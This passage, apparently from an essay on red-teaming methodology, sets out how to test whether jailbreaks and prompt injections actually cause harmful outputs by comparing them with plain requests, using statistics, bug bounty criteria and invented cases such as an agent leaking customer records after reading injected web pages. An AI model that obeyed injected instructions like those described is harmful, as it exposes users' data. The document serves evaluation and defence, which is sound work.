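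LG München I also considered knowledge in the OpenAI ruling, finding that the company had known since at least 2021 that its models could memorize training data. The court had already held that OpenAI's direct role was enough to treat it as the one making the lyrics available to the public, and it mentioned this knowledge as additional support.

Some writers want to tie degrees of responsibility to degrees of causation. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes an account of partial responsibility based on partial causal contribution. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines whether courts could divide liability this way, starting from the different things people mean when they call one cause "more important" than another. The choice of meaning matters for the weak and robust models, because the attack's share of the same 89 points was 4% or 67% depending on the order of the comparison.

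A court can still order two parties to pay 60% and 40% of the damages. That split reflects a judgment about their duties, their knowledge and the precautions they could have taken. Rerunning the model cannot supply that judgment, but it can show which precautions would have helped. For example, if a user obtains a forbidden text by spelling it out in riddles, a model that had never seen the text would also have produced it, so removing the text from the training data would not have prevented the output.

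## Success criteria for red teaming

What a sponsor counts as a success largely determines whether its red team runs the plain request. Several programs pay only for attacks that work repeatedly or on several requests, which helps rule out luck. None of the published criteria described below mentions comparing the attack with the plain request.

### What existing programs count as success

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues helped run the event, and their paper *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how the judges tightened their criteria as it went on. Participants submitted 200 reports, and the judges sent most back at the first stage of review. The most common problem was that a report showed one instance of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic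 flaw. The judges reasoned that a single harmful response might reflect only which samples the participant had picked.

During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 award for systematic failures. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks for the smaller award, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks, but the engineer went on to collect broader evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus.

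The organizers logged every prompt and response, so nobody could present only the failures. But the judging rubric covered only the importance of the flaw, the evidence for it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation, not how often the plain request would have worked. During the event, the organizers discovered that OLMo's safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it re-prompted OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Testing plain requests would have shown how much harmful output this setting let through without any jailbreak.

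OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March, in which a report that outside text can hijack an agent qualifies only if the behavior is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement gives no minimum number of runs. Five successes in ten runs would meet the threshold but be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The 50% rule would exclude the attack in the main example, which quadruples the violation rate but succeeds only 40% of the time. It would also accept an attack that succeeds 60% of the time on an agent that misbehaves 60% of the time without the attack. The missing baseline probably matters little for hijacking, since few agents send private data to strangers without prompting. It would matter more for ordinary jailbreaks, which this program excludes.

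OpenAI has a separate program for some jailbreaks that involve biological risks. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a single prompt that gets the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's earlier test of its safety classifiers required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

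Requiring several answers makes success by luck much less likely. If a model answered each of five questions 10% of the time, and the answers were independent, it would answer all five about once in 100,000 attempts. But the requirement doesn't show that the adversarial input caused the answers if the model readily answers the same questions without it. The companies presumably choose questions that their safeguards normally block, but an outsider cannot confirm this from the rules.

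Anthropic's public bug bounty policy, as of May 2026, requires steps that reproduce the problem. It excludes jailbreaks, but researchers can report those by email with enough detail for the company to replicate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that most other leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs entirely. They add that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rubrics, and have an incentive to understate it. They want developers to publish their rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals.

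### Other comparisons that programs use

Some proposals do include a baseline, but they use it to measure what an attacker gains over existing tools, rather than whether the adversarial input caused the harmful output. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores a jailbreak partly on this gain. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could have found Log4Shell. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

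Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies this comparison to a real dispute. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

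These tests compare Fable 5 under attack with other models. They suggest that the attacker gained little, but they do not show whether Fable 5 would have given the same answers to a plain request. An attacker can need a jailbreak to get past one model's safeguards even when a weaker model would provide the same output.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing results from before and after a developer adds safeguards. This comparison uses the same requests both times, so it measures the effect of the safeguards. To measure the effect of an attack, evaluators need to change the request and keep the system the same.

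### Before the first run

An evaluator who chooses the criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the attack meets. The protocol therefore starts with a written plan that names the policy, the judge, the baseline, the requests, the sampling settings and the number of runs. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise begins by having developers state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably including which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. The plan should also set two thresholds:

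- **The tolerated rate** is the highest violation rate the developer will accept for the plain request. The examples below use 2%.
- **The smallest important rise** is the smallest increase in the violation rate that would change what the developer does. The examples use 10 percentage points.

Both numbers are illustrative. A developer would probably want a much lower tolerated rate for instructions on making a weapon than for insults.

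The plan should also say when the evaluator will decline to draw a conclusion. In their study of how malicious content reaches agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp decided before calculating any outcomes not to rank the delivery channels if fewer than three categories had enough data. Only two did, so they reported that the data could not support a ranking.

A hundred runs of one request measure the attack's effect on that request only. Running ten requests ten times each gives better evidence about requests in general, but the results are not equivalent to a hundred independent observations. In the extreme case, the attack always works on four of the requests and never on the other six. The overall rate is 40%, but its margin of error as an estimate for other requests is about 30 points, not the 10 that a formula for a hundred independent runs would give. Adding requests usually improves an estimate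 for requests in general more than repeating the same ones does.

The plan should also include some harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a model which refuses every sensitive question will look robust in a test that counts only refusals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block benign prompts.

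### Running the two arms

Once a search produces a candidate attack, the evaluator keeps its wording fixed and discards the runs used to find it. Each confirmation run starts in a fresh conversation. Runs with and without the attack use the same settings and the same number of attempts per request.

The evaluator should mix the plain runs and the attack runs in random order. If all the plain runs were on Monday and all the attack runs on Tuesday, an update to the model or its filters on Monday night could look like an effect of the attack. Testers of hosted models may never learn about such an update. Mixing the runs spreads its effect across both groups, and recording the time of each run lets the evaluator check for a sudden change.

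The judge should see the base request and the response, but not the attack or any label that reveals the arm. This keeps the judge from marking a response as harmful because the prompt looked malicious. Blinding will often be incomplete, since an answer in a pirate's voice obviously came from a role-play prompt. The evaluator can test the blinding by asking the judge to guess the arm. If the guesses are much better than chance, having people check a sample of verdicts from each arm becomes more important.

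At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues gave participants no built-in way to label responses by hand, a feature they now call "the single most powerful potential addition" to the software. The automated scoring they offered instead confused participants more than it helped.

### Intervals for the main example

Suppose the evaluator in the main example runs each arm 100 fresh times and finds 40 violations with the attack and 10 without it. Earlier calculations treated these rates as exact, but another hundred runs of each would give somewhat different counts. With *n* runs per arm, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

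(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* ]

where *p*₁ is the rate with the attack and *p*₀ the rate without it. For the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, we multiply and divide the estimate by

exp( 1.96 × √[ (1 − *p*₁)/(*n p*₁) + (1 − *p*₀)/(*n p*₀) ] )

which is about 1.89 here. The excess fraction equals 1 − 1/ratio, so applying that formula to both ends of the ratio's interval gives its interval.

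| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in violation rates | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| Ratio of violation rates | 4 | 2.1 to 7.5 |
| Excess fraction | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

The evaluator should report all three, along with the counts. The excess fraction is the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN), so even at the bottom of the interval, a violation under attack was slightly more likely than not to have needed the attack. The result therefore passes the doubled-risk rule.

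But it passes narrowly. If the true rates are 10% and 40%, the whole interval for the excess fraction will be above 0.5 in only about 57% of experiments this size. Raising that to 80% requires about 170 runs per arm. The intervals also account only for sampling error, so a judge that errs more often in one arm could still produce a misleading result.

### How many runs are enough

Detecting that an attack has some effect takes fewer runs than showing that most violations would not have occurred without it. The table assumes that 10% of plain-request runs produce violations, and gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

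| True rate with the attack | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 30 |
| 20% | about 200 |
| 15% | about 690 |

Thirty runs are enough to detect a large effect, but not to establish that the plain request is safe. A model that violates its policy in 10% of plain runs will produce no violations in 30 runs about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If 30 runs produce no violations, the exact 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is 0 to 11.6%. An evaluator who sees 12 violations in 30 attack runs and none in 30 plain runs may conclude that the model is safe without the attack, even though its true rates could be close to those in the main example.

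When no run produces a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs. It is 3.6% after 100 runs, 1.8% after 200 and 1.2% after 300. Showing that a plain request stays below a tolerated rate of 2% therefore takes about 200 runs without a violation.

Testing many attacks also makes false positives more likely. If a team tests 40 useless attacks with 95% intervals, it can expect about one to appear to raise the violation rate by chance. The team can use wider intervals or retest the apparent successes.

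### Four verdicts

The intervals and the two thresholds lead to one of four verdicts on an attack.

| Verdict | Interval for the plain request's rate | Interval for the attack's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-dependent | Entirely below the tolerated rate | Excess fraction entirely above 0.5 |
| Attack-amplified | Entirely above the tolerated rate | Difference entirely above zero |
| Baseline failure | Entirely above the tolerated rate | Difference entirely below the smallest important rise |
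| Unresolved | Any other combination | Any other combination |

If an attack raises the violation rate by a real amount that is too small to matter, the rules for "attack-amplified" and "baseline failure" may both apply. The verdict is then baseline failure, because the developer would have nearly the same problem without the attack. If the violation rate under attack stays below the tolerated rate, the attack has failed and no verdict is needed.

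The main example is attack-amplified because the interval for the plain request's violation rate, about 5% to 18%, is well above the tolerated 2%, and the attack clearly raises the rate. The excess fraction passes 0.5, but calling the violations attack-dependent for that reason would hide the model's failures on the plain request.

Each verdict describes an attack on a particular system, relative to a stated baseline. To assess what caused the harmful output in a single transcript, the evaluator still needs the bounds on PN.

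### Three cases

In these invented cases, all runs are fresh and the judge is accurate.

A role-play jailbreak produces violations in 70 of 200 runs, while the plain request produces none in 200. The upper limit on the plain request's violation rate is 1.8%, below the tolerated rate. The ratio formula does not work with a count of zero, but dividing the lower limit for the attack (about 28%) by the upper limit for the plain request gives a cautious ratio of about 15. The excess fraction is then above 0.9, so the violations are attack-dependent. Training the model to resist this kind of role-play would address nearly all of them.

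If an elaborate attack prompt produces violations in 183 of 300 runs and the plain request produces them in 180 of 300, the difference is 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from about −7 to +9. These results don't show that the attack adds anything, so this is a baseline failure, and the developer should work on how the model handles the plain request.

With 100 runs in each arm and almost the same rates (61% and 60%), the interval would have run from about −13 to +15 points. The verdict would have been unresolved, because the attack might have added more than 10 points. Even with 300 runs, some violations may not have happened without the attack. PN could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.66, because the attack could prevent some violations while causing others.

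In the earlier case, an assistant leaks customer records after reading two web pages that contain the same instruction. The evaluator needs to remove each page and also test each one alone, which takes four arms, here with 200 runs each.

| Pages containing the instruction | Runs that leak the records |
|---|---|
| Both | 180 (90%) |
| Page 1 only | 176 (88%) |
| Page 2 only | 178 (89%) |
| Neither | 0 |

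Suppose the evaluator removes only page 1. The "plain" rate is then 89%, and page 1 adds 1 percentage point, with an interval from −5 to +7. By the rules above, this is a baseline failure. Removing only page 2 leads to the same verdict. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the assistant leaks records without any attack.

Including an arm with neither page corrects the mistake. Relative to that baseline, the leak is attack-dependent, and either page alone is enough to cause it. The report should give the verdict for the pair and state that each page is sufficient on its own.

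### Severe outputs

One confirmed transcript of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent justifies urgent action, whatever happens in the control arm. A developer should not wait for 200 runs before restricting access or warning others. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating for a sufficiently severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

Developers cannot tell from the severity of a harmful output what they need to repair. If the model gives the same harmful instructions in response to a plain request as it does to a jailbreak, an attacker needs no special skill, and filtering out the jailbreak will not solve the problem. Evaluators should therefore report the severity of the output separately from what the attack contributed.

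Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. In a trial, more patients may survive for three years on a new treatment than on the standard one, but whether the new treatment is better also depends on side effects and perhaps cost. Similarly, a success rate alone cannot establish which attack or failure is worse.

### The cost of testing

The protocol takes little time and compute for short chatbot responses, but much more for agents that work for hours. It also takes a lot of labor for attacks in which a person has to guide every conversation. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs in several ways.

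A red team could reserve the full confirmation protocol for attacks it plans to publish or train against. It could first rerun each candidate attack five or ten times and drop those that never work again. The DEF CON judges used a similar layered review, in which a report had to pass quick checks before it received a full review.

Attacks on the same request can also share a baseline arm. For ten attacks with 100 runs each, separate baselines would take another 1,000 runs, while a shared baseline of about 316 runs gives more precise comparisons. The most efficient baseline size is roughly the number of runs per attack times the square root of the number of attacks. The baseline runs still have to be mixed in with all the attack runs, and if the baseline rate is too high or too low by chance, the error will affect all ten comparisons.

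Evaluators can also stop early when the answer is clear. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Evaluators should choose the stopping rule before testing begins. If there is no real effect, an evaluator who checks an ordinary significance test ten times during an experiment and stops at the first positive result will still report an effect about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

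If even these methods cost too much, the evaluator can publish the transcript and its severity and mark the attribution as unresolved. That is still useful to a developer, who can rerun the model more cheaply than most outsiders.

### Attackers who keep trying

Real attackers can try many times. Raconteur reports that in AI Security Institute tests, 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, a success rate of only about 3.4% per attempt, yet every model failed at least once. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) also reports that the institute found every system it tested could be bypassed in some way.

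The one-shot comparison still matters, even though with 50 tries both the attack and the plain request in the main example succeed almost every time. An attacker needs an average of 2.5 tries with the attack and 10 without it. If the provider closes an account after five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% with the attack and 41% without it. If nearly every system fails eventually, the effort an attacker needs is more informative than whether the attacker can succeed at all.

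Red teams should therefore report separately how many tries an attack took, the time and skill involved, and the chance of detection. The work of finding an attack is different from the work of using it. In Anthropic's ten-question test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, but anyone who obtained a working prompt would skip that work. Anthropic's draft severity scale has separate scores for how easily someone can obtain the technique and how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses red teaming to estimate the effort attackers need, then uses that estimate to model how much the AI system would help them.

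Severity, attribution and attacker effort can each change without the others. If the developer in the main example stopped the model from answering the plain request but left the attack's success rate at 40%, the attribution would change from attack-amplified to attack-dependent. The output would be just as harmful, and someone who already had the jailbreak would still need an average of 2.5 tries. Limiting each account to two attempts would increase the effort an attacker needs but would not change the attribution.
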